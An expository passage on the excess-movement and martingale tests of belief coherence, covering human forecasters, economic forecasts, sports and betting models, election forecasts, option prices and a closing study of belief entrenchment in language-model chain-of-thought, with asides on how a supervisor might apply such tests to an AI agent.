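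Mild faults remain slow to detect. The overreactor with β = 1.2 has a normalised excess movement of roughly 1.2, or about 0.05 of excess on each resolving path from 0.5. With stakes of 1 − 2p, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by at most the excess movement. A wealth of 20 has a logarithm of 3.0, so reaching it typically takes at least 60 tasks, and random losses make the wait longer.

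## Human forecasters who moved too much and economists who moved too slowly

Augenblick and Rabin also applied the excess-movement test to thousands of volunteers who forecast world events between 2011 and 2014. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, had recruited them for a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The volunteers chose which events to forecast, gave a probability for each, and could revise it whenever they liked. The organisers encouraged revisions and paid people for taking part, but not for accuracy.

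The data cover 3,408 forecasters and 291 events. Each forecaster made an average of 119 reports on 55 events, or about two per event. Few forecasters entered 0% or 100% once the answer was known, so Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome to the end of each path, for a total of 593,218 beliefs. A typical path has a first report, one revision and the outcome.

### Twenty per cent too much movement

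The average change in belief had a movement of 0.082 but reduced uncertainty by only 0.068. Normalised excess movement was therefore 1.20, and 64% of forecasters had positive excess movement.

Half a million beliefs are weaker evidence than they seem because many of them concern the same events. When a ceasefire collapses, hundreds of people may revise the same forecast in the same week, and one surprising outcome can raise everyone's score. Augenblick and Rabin therefore clustered their standard errors by person and by event, which allows for correlation among reports that share either one. The excess was still about four standard errors above zero. The 64% figure is not adjusted for this correlation, so a few upsets among the 291 shared events could push most forecasters above zero together.

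Differences between forecasters are more convincing evidence. A coherent forecaster's excess movement in the first half of a year cannot predict their excess movement in the second half. In the tournament, the correlation between the two halves was 0.23. Many people had reported too rarely for their scores to be reliable. Among those with an above-average number of reports, the correlation was 0.71. Bad luck with particular events would not produce such stable differences between people, but a habit of careless reporting could. Augenblick and Rabin therefore also asked how much readout noise would be needed to explain the result.

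Suppose a forecaster believes p but reports p + ε, where the error ε averages zero and is independent of everything else. Because p is in both factors of the one-step excess movement, (2p − 1)(p − p′), the error adds a 2ε² term. This raises average excess movement by 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the error, so noise always looks like too much movement. Matching the tournament's average excess of 0.0137 per change would take an error variance of about 0.007, or a standard deviation of about 0.08. Errors must be smaller near 0 and 1, where reports have less room to vary, so they would have to be larger in the middle. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that the standard deviation would have to be about 0.13 at p = 0.5. Someone who believed 50% would then report anything from about 25% to 75%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

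Rounding is harder to dismiss as a source of the excess movement. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that forecasters in the tournament most often left their forecasts unchanged, and that the next most common revisions were 10 and 5 percentage points. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding a coherent reasoner's beliefs to the nearest 5% made almost no difference, but rounding to the nearest 10% raised normalised excess movement to 1.09, nearly half the tournament's excess above 1. The size and direction of the effect changed erratically with the strength of the evidence, so nobody can simply subtract it from the tournament's figure.

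### What the outcomes contribute

A supervisor watching an agent at work has no outcome to add to the path. Without the outcomes, the tournament's average excess movement falls from 0.0137 to 0.0098 per change, but average uncertainty reduction falls proportionally more, from 0.068 to 0.031. The normalised figure therefore rises to 1.32, and only this higher figure comes from a test that does not use the truth.

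The last step, from the final report to the outcome, accounts for about three quarters of the uncertainty reduction and 60% of the excess movement, by a rough calculation from the published averages. The normalised excess movement for this step alone is about 1.16. Excess movement here means that claims believed at, say, 90% came true less than 90% of the time. A large part of the headline result is therefore ordinary overconfidence, which a calibration test would also have found.

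The figure of 1.32 has a different weakness, which is that forecasters chose when to report. A coherent forecaster might give a peace deal an 80% chance, knowing there is a 40% chance of a setback that would lower this belief to 50%, and that otherwise the deal will go through. If the forecaster reports a revision only after a setback, every revision in the data is a drop from 0.8 to 0.5, with an excess movement of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the forecaster looks incoherent. Adding the outcomes fixes this, because the cases without a setback then appear as moves from 0.8 to 1, each with an excess of −0.12. The average excess is then 0.4 × 0.18 − 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.

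Some of the 32% could come from this kind of selective reporting. A supervisor can avoid this by asking an agent for its belief on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for it to volunteer one.

### Large revisions and poor first guesses

Atanasov and colleagues studied how forecasters' revision habits related to their accuracy in the same tournament. For 515 people who had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions, they used each person's behaviour on a random half of the questions to predict their accuracy on the other half. The average revision was 20 percentage points. People who made smaller revisions were more accurate, and so were people who revised more often. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, those who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.29, and those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.43.

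They also calculated excess movement for each question and averaged it by type of forecaster, splitting the group at the median in two ways.

| Forecasters | Average excess movement per question |
|---|---|
| Revised more often than the median | 0.024 |
| Revised less often than the median | 0.044 |
| Smaller revisions than the median | 0.006 |
| Larger revisions than the median | 0.074 |

These figures agree with those of Augenblick and Rabin, whose 0.0137 per change comes to about 0.03 per question. Both sets of figures come from the same tournament, so the agreement is not a replication. The people who revised less often had more excess movement, so frequent revision was not the problem.

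If anything, the forecasters underreacted to news, even though they moved too much. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each person's forecasts with every revision made up to 30% larger or smaller, then scored the last one. Smaller revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, while revisions 20–30% larger improved them by 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

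The two results are compatible if the first forecasts were too extreme. Suppose someone starts at 90% when the evidence supports only 60%. If they never revise, their expected excess movement by the time the answer arrives is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.24, although they have not overreacted to any news. If they revise to 80% and then to 70%, they move in the right direction but not far enough. Their path still has too much movement because they started too high, and larger revisions would have improved their last forecast.

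Other evidence from the tournament fits this account. The size of a person's revisions predicted the accuracy of their first forecast much better than that of their last. People who revised often started out no more accurate than others but ended up more accurate. An excess-movement score of 1.20 therefore isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster reads too much into new evidence or was overconfident before any arrived. These problems have different remedies, so a supervisor who finds excess movement in an agent should check its first report separately.

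A supervisor could use the size of revisions to help choose between forecasters before any outcomes are known. Revision size had a correlation of 0.45 with error on other questions, compared with 0.75 for a forecaster's past error. Small revisions would be a bad target, though, because an agent rewarded for them could stop responding to evidence. Atanasov and colleagues warn that telling people to make small revisions would not make them more accurate, and in their simulation, shrinking everyone's revisions made the forecasts worse.

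One hour of training reduced the size of revisions by 12% and improved accuracy. The training covered base rates and how to combine sources, but gave no general advice to revise in small steps. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the improvement in accuracy. They suspect that attention to base rates gave forecasters better starting points.

A later study, *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate* (Karvetski, 2022), looked at revision on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform, during a challenge that ran from February to September 2021. It reached the conclusion stated in its title.

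### Economists who revise too slowly

Economists had been testing forecast revisions for decades before the tournament. Professional forecasters predict next year's growth or inflation, then revise the figure several times before the year is over. If a forecast is the best available, its next revision should be unpredictable.

In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982 to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to the consensus forecast. They found that the forecasters were slow to incorporate news. Nordhaus (1987) then set out the general test in *Forecasting Efficiency*, where a forecast is weakly efficient if its revisions and its final error are uncorrelated with its own past revisions. This is the momentum test applied to a quantity instead of a probability, and the revisions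 can be tested without knowing the outcomes.

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. The consistency across such different subjects is striking, although the tests were not independent, because the same surprises affect forecasts made in the same years. If each test had been an independent coin toss, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than one in a trillion.

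A simple model of smoothing shows what the correlation measures. Suppose that new data lower the best forecast of growth from 3% to 2%, and that a forecaster closes half of the remaining gap each month. The published forecasts are 2.5%, 2.25% and 2.125%, and each revision is half the size of the one before. In general, if the forecaster leaves a fraction k of the gap open each time, then

next revision = k × last revision + (1 − k) × new information.

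Regressing each revision on the previous one gives a slope, k. For a coherent forecaster, k is zero because new information is unpredictable.

Nordhaus and Durlauf suggest that forecasters avoid large, rapid changes because they dislike looking inconsistent. They also saw possible signs that forecasters moved towards the consensus. If reluctance to look inconsistent is the cause, a forecaster may expect 2% growth while publishing 2.5%. But a forecaster who takes three months to absorb the news would publish the same numbers. The test detects slow revision in both cases but can't show whether the forecaster is learning slowly or withholding part of what they know. A supervisor would have the same difficulty with an agent that gradually lowered its stated confidence in a plan.

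Averaging forecasts can also create momentum that no individual forecaster shows. Suppose half a panel reads a report in January and the other half reads it in February. Each member revises once, fully and correctly, but the panel's average moves by half the required amount each month. Nordhaus and Durlauf studied individual forecasters as well as the consensus, so averaging cannot explain all of their evidence. The same problem would arise if several agents' reports were averaged before testing.

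These studies followed forecasts of a single event. Nordhaus (1985), in a working paper with the same title as the 1987 article, noted that most earlier studies had compared forecasts of different events, such as a series of one-year-ahead forecasts. Following one event can make the test more powerful, and it avoids false comparisons when the world becomes calmer or more turbulent. But one event supplies only a handful of revisions, and Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considered how far researchers can pool revisions across events.

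Later studies again found slow revision, though not in every forecast. *An evaluation of the forecasts of the federal reserve* (Joutz, Clements and Stekler, 2007) found smoothing in the Greenbook inflation forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepared from 1974 to 1997. *Evaluating the Efficiency of the FOMC's New Economic Projections* (Arai, 2014) examined the projections that the policymakers who set interest rates have published since 2007. It found strongly correlated revisions for unemployment but generally not for inflation.

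Another test compares forecast revisions with the errors that remain after them, so it requires known outcomes. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* describes how Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied it in 2015 to inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. When forecasters had revised upwards, inflation tended to be higher than the revised forecasts.

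### Testing a number instead of a probability

Excess movement is much harder to define for a growth forecast than for a probability because, as with share prices, the expected value alone does not determine the variance. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, some coherent forecaster is almost certain to produce it. At each step, a tiny chance of an enormous move in the other direction keeps the average change at zero.

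The comparison becomes possible again if the forecaster also states a variance. On average, the sum of squared revisions must equal the reduction in stated variance. For example, a forecaster might expect growth of 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The variance is then 1, so the squared revisions, including the last step to the true figure, should add up to 1 on average. If they typically add up to 3, the forecaster is moving too much or was too sure at the start. If the revisions are tracked until the answer is known, the forecaster needs to state the variance only once, at the beginning.

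Knowing the minimum and maximum possible answers also helps, but not much. Expected movement cannot exceed (maximum − forecast) × (forecast − minimum). For a forecast of p between 0 and 1, this bound is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no question. Suppose an agent expects 30 of 40 software tests to pass. The bound is 10 × 30 = 300, which would be the actual variance only if either all 40 tests or none would pass. If the agent's real standard deviation is two tests, the variance is 4, and its forecast could move 75 times too much without exceeding the bound. Asking the agent for its variance, or for the probability that at least 30 tests will pass, would be far better.

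Tests for predictable drift don't need a variance, because a coherent forecaster's expected value of any quantity is a martingale. Nordhaus's test is therefore valid in principle for growth, oil prices or anything else with a finite expected value. In practice, the data may lack the rare, large revisions, as with the candidate who avoids gaffes. Suppose an inflation forecast has a 1% chance each month of rising 9.9 points because of a crisis, and otherwise falls by 0.1 points. These changes average zero, but the forecast will fall for 50 months in a row about 60% of the time. The betting test described earlier can't remove this risk, since its guarantee requires a limit on how far a forecast can move in one step.

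Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, developed further tests that need no outcomes. They wanted to avoid outcomes because statistical agencies revise economic data for years, so it is often unclear whether a forecaster was predicting the first published figure or the final one. Their tests replace the outcome with the forecaster's own last forecast. If the forecaster is coherent, every earlier forecast should be the best available prediction of the last one.

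Let L be an early forecast, M a later one and S the last, and let d = M − L be the first revision. If the forecaster is coherent, nothing known at the time of L predicts d, and nothing known at the time of M predicts S − M. Since S = L + d + (S − M), the covariance of S with d must then equal the variance of d. Patton and Timmermann test the looser condition that the variance of d is at most twice this covariance. Random noise in M increases the variance without affecting the covariance, so a noisy enough forecaster violates the bound. In simulations of 100 quarters in which every forecast was equally noisy, this test detected the fault roughly 70% to 99% of the time. The better-known test, which checks whether forecast errors shrink as the event approaches, had almost no power.

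The bound does not catch smoothing, though. When revisions continue in the same direction, S moves further in the direction of d, which raises the covariance. A second test for smoothing regresses the last forecast on the earliest one and on the revisions in between. For a coherent forecaster, every slope is 1. A forecaster who always leaves half the gap open would have a slope of 1.5 on the latest of those revisions, because the final revision adds another half as much.

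Patton and Timmermann applied these tests to Greenbook forecasts from 1981 to 2000 and rejected coherence for growth and for both inflation measures. The forecasts of consumer price inflation violated the covariance bound, which points to noise or reversal, although Joutz and colleagues had found smoothing in Greenbook inflation forecasts from an overlapping period. Both findings may be right, because forecasts can have different faults depending on how far ahead they look. Central bank forecasts also often assume a particular path for interest rates, so they may not be the staff's best prediction. Patton and Timmermann acknowledge that this can make such tests reject too often or too rarely.

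A forecaster can use a model consistently and still fail the test. In one of their examples, a variable depends weakly on its previous value (with a coefficient of 0.1) and strongly on the value before that (0.8). The forecaster uses a model that includes only the previous value, with a coefficient of 0.5, at every horizon. The forecast made one period ahead should differ more from the one made three periods ahead than from the one made two periods ahead, because more news arrives over the longer gap. But the mean squared difference is 0.16 times the variable's variance for the longer gap and 0.19 times for the shorter one. The error is detectable from the revisions because the data follow the real process rather than the forecaster's model.

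By contrast, someone who invented the data as well could pass. Patton and Timmermann point out that optimal forecasts of an artificial series would show no fault, even if that series were unrelated to the real one. They therefore describe tests that don't use outcomes as tests of internal consistency.

### Too much and too slow at once

One path can show both the tournament forecasters' fault and the economists', although the two appear to be opposites. Suppose a belief goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each change continues in the direction of the last, as in the economists' forecasts, but excess movement is positive, at 0.18, because the reasoner has moved three times and become less certain. If the belief instead went from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the momentum would be the same, but excess movement would be −0.06 because the changes lead away from 0.5.

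An overconfident start followed by slow correction would therefore explain the tournament results without any overreaction to news. Some of the apparent contrast between the tournament forecasters and the economists may come from limits in the data. Momentum is hard to detect in the tournament data because a typical path has only one revision before the outcome, and overconfidence is hard to detect in the economists' forecasts because they usually come without a variance.

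The two sets of forecasters also had different reasons to revise. Economists publish under their own names, or their institution's, to readers who may take a sharp reversal as a sign of incompetence. The volunteers whom Atanasov and colleagues studied worked alone and did not see one another's forecasts. They received gift certificates worth $150 or $250 for forecasting at least 25 questions, regardless of how they revised. The top fifty in each group appeared on a leaderboard, so the volunteers had a reason to be accurate but little reason to look consistent.

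The strength of the evidence may matter too. Augenblick and colleagues found that people tend to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. None of these studies varied the audience while holding the evidence fixed, so they cannot show how much of the economists' slowness came from concern for their reputations. That experiment is easy to run with an agent. A supervisor could give two copies the same evidence, show only one its earlier reports, and compare how quickly each revises.

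## A baseball model, election forecasts and market prices

Computer models can fail the same tests as human forecasters. FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. It finds games from roughly the previous ten years that reached a similar situation (the same inning and number of outs, for example) and reports how often teams in that position won. In a May 2008 game, a San Diego Padres batter tied the score with a home run in the eighth inning, and the Padres' estimated chance of winning jumped from 26.8% to 59.6%.

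Augenblick and Rabin tested these estimates for 11,753 games played from 2006 to 2010 and found a normalised excess movement of 0.931. By the published totals, uncertainty fell by about 0.249 per game, as expected if games start near even odds, but movement averaged only 0.232. The gap is small, but with 926,083 changes in the data it is more than nine standard errors from zero.

They suggest three ways in which a well-built model could fail. The game may have changed, so that teams leading 3–1 in the ninth inning won 90% of the time in the old records but always win now. The model may define situations so finely that few past games match, which makes its estimates noisy. Or it may define them so coarsely that it leaves out relevant information about earlier play. Suppose a team wins every game in which it leads 2–0, but teams leading 2–1 win only 75% of the time overall. A model that uses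 only the current score is still well calibrated, but it will drop from 100% to 75% when the opponent scores, even though this team is still certain to win.

Augenblick and Rabin don't choose between these explanations, but the direction of the error favours the first. When the model gives a team a 90% chance and the team then wins, that adds −0.08 to the excess. Noise raises the excess, as it did for human forecasters. So does the forgetting in the example, where the drop from 1 to 0.75 has an excess of 0.25 and the later return to 1 offsets only half of it.

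Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, derived a similar rule for total movement and applied it to models that predict the winners of professional basketball games. They also offer a filter that corrects a forecast's volatility after the fact, so the model doesn't have to be rebuilt. The filter is guaranteed to reduce the forecast's mean squared error.

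### The dispute over the 2016 election

Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, accused forecasters of "stark errors" in the 2016 US presidential race. His examples were forecasts that gave Donald Trump a 0.1% to 3% chance of winning, and a revision from 48% to 15%.

Taleb treats a forecast as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins. Forecasters should be willing to buy or sell at their own price, so anyone who can predict their next revision can profit from it. This argument restates the martingale property in financial terms. Taleb adds that when the final vote is more uncertain, the price should be closer to 50% and vary less in the time that remains.

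Numbers from a later race illustrate the pull towards 50%. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, suppose that Joe Biden is expected to get 54% of the vote and needs 51.7% to win. His chance of winning is about 87% if the forecast's standard deviation is two percentage points, but 77% if it is three.

Madeka (2017), in *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes*, made a similar argument about FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting website that gave Hillary Clinton a 90% chance of winning in August and 55% in October. Madeka wrote that a forecaster who believes the probabilities will move this much should report 50%.

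Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, accepted that uncertainty pulls a forecast towards 50% but showed that it need not make the forecast steadier. Suppose the polls follow a random walk and the race starts tied. Halfway through the campaign, a candidate's lead has a standard deviation of s. The changes still to come have the same standard deviation, because the same amount of time remains. The candidate's chance of winning therefore depends only on the lead divided by s. Doubling the volatility of the polls makes any given lead less secure but also doubles the typical lead, so the two effects cancel. However volatile the polls are, the halfway forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

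The movement rule leads to the same conclusion without assuming a random walk. Under it, a coherent forecast's expected movement, up to and including the result, depends only on its starting point. Greater uncertainty can bring the starting point closer to 50%, but that raises the expected movement towards its maximum of 0.25. A forecast could stay at 50% all year, but then all 0.25 of the movement would come in one jump when the result arrived. In Clayton's example, a third of the 0.25 comes in the first half of the campaign and two thirds in the second.

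Taleb and Madeka (2019), in *All roads lead to quantitative finance*, replied that Taleb's paper had not been about FiveThirtyEight at all. They also objected that a trader prices the volatility still to come, given today's polls, whereas Clayton had looked at the range of prices that seemed possible at the outset. Their most useful contribution was a trading strategy. The trader bets against the forecast whenever it is away from its starting value, with a stake of twice the distance. The total profit is then

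movement − (last belief − first belief)².

For a forecast that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1, the squared term is always 0.25, so the profit is exactly the excess movement. Taleb and Madeka say this profit is guaranteed if the forecast varies too much, but nobody can know in advance that it will. Against a coherent forecaster, the strategy breaks even on average, and it loses money in campaigns where one candidate pulls steadily ahead.

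The probabilities in these sources allow a rough check of the 2016 forecasts. *Unskewing the Election* (2016) reports that FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton about a 70% chance on the morning of the election. The Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* put her chance at 98–99% and said it had been at that level for some time. The last column of the table below gives the worst-case 5% cutoff for a single path.

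| Forecast | Chance of a Clinton win | Starting uncertainty | Movement | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.90, 0.55, 0.70, 0 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Princeton | 0.99, 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

FiveThirtyEight's forecast passes despite its swings, while the steady forecast fails. Using only three points leaves out FiveThirtyEight's smaller swings, but a change of two percentage points every day for 100 days would add only 0.04 to the total. Starting in August also makes FiveThirtyEight look worse than it should, because that starting point was a high chosen after the fact. Clayton gives a narrower range, 55% to 85% over the last five months, possibly because the site ran several versions of its model.

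The Princeton forecast fails only because an event to which it gave almost no probability happened, so reaching this verdict required knowing the outcome. The failure supports Taleb's complaint about forecasters who gave Trump almost no chance, although 2016 attracts this kind of scrutiny because it was an upset. The complaint about the jump from 48% to 15% has less support. That revision had a movement of 0.109 and reduced uncertainty by 0.122, so its movement was slightly less than the rule requires on average.

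FiveThirtyEight's pass is weak evidence of coherence, because the cutoff is so high. A forecaster's probabilities are guaranteed to be martingales only under the forecaster's own model, and only if the forecaster actually computes them as conditional probabilities from that model. Clayton assumes both conditions when he argues that election forecasts must be coherent because probabilities conditional on a forecaster's information are automatically martingales. Gelman and colleagues, who worked on *The Economist*'s 2020 forecast, would not expect either their own forecast or FiveThirtyEight's to have the martingale property, and they call this a flaw. They think *The Economist*'s model was too confident of a Biden win in the early months because it took account of current economic conditions but not of how they might change before November.

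Polls can also move predictably. In July 1988, a well-informed political scientist would have expected them to shift towards George H. W. Bush. A reasonable forecast would already have included that shift, according to Gelman and colleagues, but a simple average of the polls would not. *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting* (2023) describes how forecasts based on such averages jump up and down in ways that violate the martingale property.

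Clayton and Madeka continued the argument in the comments on *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog. Clayton thought there was no way to tell whether FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were too volatile, but Madeka thought the trading strategy could be used to find out. Clayton is nearly right about a single election, because reaching Augenblick and Rabin's minimum total movement of 3 would take about 12 races that start at even odds, or 48 years of US presidential elections.

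### Betting prices that look coherent on average

Sports betting supplies far more data. On Betfair, a British exchange, people bet against one another, and the odds they agree on imply a probability. Augenblick and Rabin collected bets on the winners of 286,257 events in five sports, all made during play. They kept only the first transaction in each minute, because prices jitter when trading is fast.

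Normalised excess movement was 1.046. Much of the remaining excess came from very small trades. The figure fell to 1.012 when Augenblick and Rabin dropped trades smaller than 1% of the average size, and to 1.004 when they dropped those smaller than 10%. American football was the exception among the five sports, at 1.16 with the 1% limit and 1.07 with the 10% limit.

A figure of 1.01 suggests an almost perfectly coherent market, but two errors nearly cancelled in that total. Augenblick and colleagues divided each game in the same data into 24 time windows. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game, when movement was greater than uncertainty reduction, and too little later on, when it was smaller.

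They measured the pattern by regressing average movement in each window on average uncertainty reduction. For a coherent market, the line has a slope of 1 and passes through zero. The actual slopes ranged from 0.81 in basketball to 0.95 in hockey, and every line started above zero. For basketball, the fitted line is

movement = 0.0018 + 0.806 × uncertainty reduction.

The line predicts a movement of 0.0058 in a window where uncertainty falls by 0.005, which is 17% too much, and a movement of 0.0179 in a window where uncertainty falls by 0.02, which is 10% too little. Five windows of the first kind and two of the second would together have a normalised excess movement of almost exactly 1, although none of the seven is coherent.

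The late shortfall is stronger evidence of a fault in the market than the early excess. Random errors in the price would add a roughly constant amount of movement to every window, which would also make the line start above zero. For basketball, errors with a standard deviation of three percentage points would be enough to produce this effect. But random errors can only add movement, so they cannot explain why late prices move too little.

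One possible explanation is that prices stay too close to 50%. If a team trades at 80% when its true chance of winning is 90%, the step from that price to the result has an average excess of −0.06. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political contracts often trade too close to 50% on two other exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. It warns against reading a raw price as a probability without considering the subject, the time remaining and the size of the trades.

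A supervisor can look for the same cancellation in an agent by computing excess movement separately for the early, middle and late parts of its tasks. The supervisor has to divide the tasks by something known in advance, such as the number of steps taken. Sorting steps by how far the belief moved would make a coherent agent look faulty, because large movements have large excesses on average.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

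Augenblick and colleagues think the market's two faults have one cause, which they first studied in an experiment. They told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, green or purple, with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds, and the other had more spades in the same proportion. Each person saw one card and stated the probability that each deck had been picked. For example, if 55% of the green deck were diamonds, a diamond should raise the probability of green from 50% to 55%.

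The experiment used 16 strengths of evidence, from cards that were right 50.5% of the time to cards that were right about 95% of the time. People overreacted to cards that were right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to those that were right more than two thirds of the time. They treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was. Most earlier research had found underreaction but had hardly looked at weak evidence. A survey of 21 papers listed over 500 experimental treatments, none of which used evidence that was right less than 60% of the time.

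Let S be the true strength of the evidence, measured as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The average response fitted the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76.

Since the exponent is below 1, perceived strength grows too slowly as the evidence gets stronger. Evidence that should take a belief from 50% to 55% takes it to about 56.5%, but evidence that should take it to 90% takes it only to 83%. Overreaction changes to underreaction at the point where the evidence should take the belief to 64%.

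When the card carried no information, 96% of those who saw it answered exactly "50%", so a dislike of giving that answer probably doesn't explain the apparent overreaction to weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to imprecise perception. Someone unsure how strong a piece of evidence is will guess something close to the usual strength. In support of this, people with lower scores on a short reasoning test made larger errors in both directions, and errors became smaller with practice.

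To see what the formula predicts for markets, they simulated a game with 27 periods in which one of two evenly matched teams scores in each period. The first score is weak evidence, raising the scoring team's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%, a movement of 0.006. The last score is usually irrelevant because the game is already decided, but about 15% of the time it breaks a tie and changes the belief by 0.5, a movement of 0.25. Its average movement is therefore 0.039, more than six times that of the first score.

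For a coherent observer, the curves of average movement and average uncertainty reduction coincide as they rise throughout the game. The movement curve is higher throughout for an observer who always overreacts and lower for one who always underreacts. The curves cross only for the observer who follows the experimental formula. This observer's movement is too high early in the game, when the evidence is weak, and too low towards the end, when the evidence is strong.

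The betting data show the same crossing, but they are less conclusive than the experiment because nobody knows how strong the evidence was at each moment of a real game. The time remaining is only a stand-in for that strength, and other things also change during a game, including who is trading. The published version (2025) adds a more naturalistic experiment and reports the same pattern there. The formula describes people, so language models have to be tested separately.

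### Option prices and attitudes to risk

The result of a hockey game hardly changes how much an extra dollar is worth to most of the people betting on it, but a stock market crash makes an extra dollar worth more to investors. Stock index options are contracts whose payout depends on the level of the index on a fixed date. Together, the prices of options with different terms imply a probability for each range of the index. Because investors will pay extra for a contract that pays out in a crash, the implied probability of a crash is higher than the probability they actually assign to it.

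Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, describe the distortion with a number, φ, which is how many times more an investor values a dollar in one state of the world than in another. The odds implied by prices are φ times the odds the investor believes. Suppose φ is 9 and the implied probability falls from 0.90 to 0.10. The implied odds fall from 9 to 1/9, so the believed odds fall from 1 to 1/81. The investor's belief therefore falls from 0.50 to about 0.01, which is still a large change and would be suspicious if it kept reversing.

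This distortion can make a coherent investor fail the original test. If the investor with an implied probability of 0.90 and a belief of 0.50 learns the answer, the implied probability moves to 1 or 0 with equal chances. The average movement is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, but the implied uncertainty was 0.09. The excess of 0.32 comes entirely from the investor's preferences.

Augenblick and Lazarus therefore loosen the test. For each starting price and each value of φ, they calculate a limit on the average excess that a coherent investor could produce, whatever kind of evidence arrives. The limit rises with φ, so they can find the smallest φ that would permit the excess in the data and ask whether anyone could plausibly be that averse to risk.

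They applied the test to options on the S&P 500 index, comparing neighbouring outcomes such as returns of about 0% and 5%. Comparing two prices at the same moment removes anything that affects both equally, including the changes in interest rates that complicated Shiller's test of share prices. They also used trading within the day to estimate the noise in option prices, then subtracted its effect.

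The prices still moved too much. Satisfying the most cautious version of the limit generally required implausibly large values of φ, and in many cases no value could satisfy a tighter version. A later version of the paper, *Excess Movement in Option-Implied Beliefs* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2025), again reports that prices routinely break the limits.

The test assumes that φ stays constant over the life of an option. If φ varied, prices would move even if beliefs didn't change. Augenblick and Lazarus point out that predictable changes in φ would be irrational, because investors could foresee changes in how much they will value a dollar in the same future state. In their simulations, rational variation in φ had very little effect. They also found that excess movement was strongly related to measures of overreaction and had no detectable relation to measures of how much φ varied. This makes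 volatile beliefs the more likely explanation, but prices alone cannot rule out volatile preferences.

Options also show the crossing pattern found in sports. Augenblick and colleagues found too much movement when expiry was far off and too little from about ten trading days before it. Adjusting for risk changed the slope of the regression only from 0.68 to 0.73.

Beliefs inferred from choices also reflect the chooser's preferences. An AI agent that checks its patch a third time may doubt the patch, or it may be confident but face a heavy penalty for mistakes. Augenblick and Lazarus did not need to know investors' preferences because they assumed that those preferences stayed fixed while beliefs changed. If the penalty changes halfway through the agent's task, its choices may change even if its beliefs do not, and an observer who infers beliefs from those choices will wrongly conclude that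 the beliefs changed.

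## Language models that think again without new evidence

In the cases so far, beliefs moved in response to news, such as a goal, a poll or an inflation figure. Researchers have found that a language model's beliefs can also drift without news, both when a user tells the model to reason at length before it answers and when a user asks it the same question a hundred times in a row. The first finding depends heavily on how the researchers extracted beliefs from text, and the second on whether the model treats every repetition as the same question.

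### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues had models work through questions by chain of thought, which means writing out their reasoning in steps before giving an answer. They assigned a probability to each step and fitted a straight line to the changes:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × (belief before the change) + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which is zero for a coherent reasoner. A positive score means that higher beliefs tend to rise relative to lower ones, and He and colleagues interpret this as entrenchment.

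The questions came from three domains. The first was event forecasting, drawn from the forecasting platform Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The second was r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post strongly held opinions and invite counterarguments. The third was paper review, in which the model read a paper's abstract and reviews and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept the paper.

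He et al. tested six models under three conditions: no system prompt, a "critical thinking" prompt that told the model to consider that it might be wrong, and a "prior-conforming" prompt that told it to argue only for its existing belief and never hint at the opposite view. They ran 54 experimental combinations with chain of thought and another 54 in which two copies of a model debated each other.

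The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups. The table shows averages of the published scores and how many were positive and statistically significant.

| Domain | Chain of thought: average score | Significantly positive | Debate: average score | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
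| Paper review | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

He et al. report chain-of-thought averages of 0.037, 0.103 and 0.086. The last figure is higher than the one in the table because three negative scores were averaged as if they were positive.

The scores are per step, so small values can compound. Suppose a model starts with a belief of 0.6 on one question and 0.4 on another. With a score of 0.037, the gap between them grows from 0.2 to about 0.29 after ten steps. With a score of 0.103, it grows to about 0.53.

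Debate seems to help in forecasting, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero and 12 were negative. A pooled regression led He and colleagues to conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. But in paper review, the average debate score was more than twice the chain-of-thought score, so the benefit doesn't extend to every kind of question.

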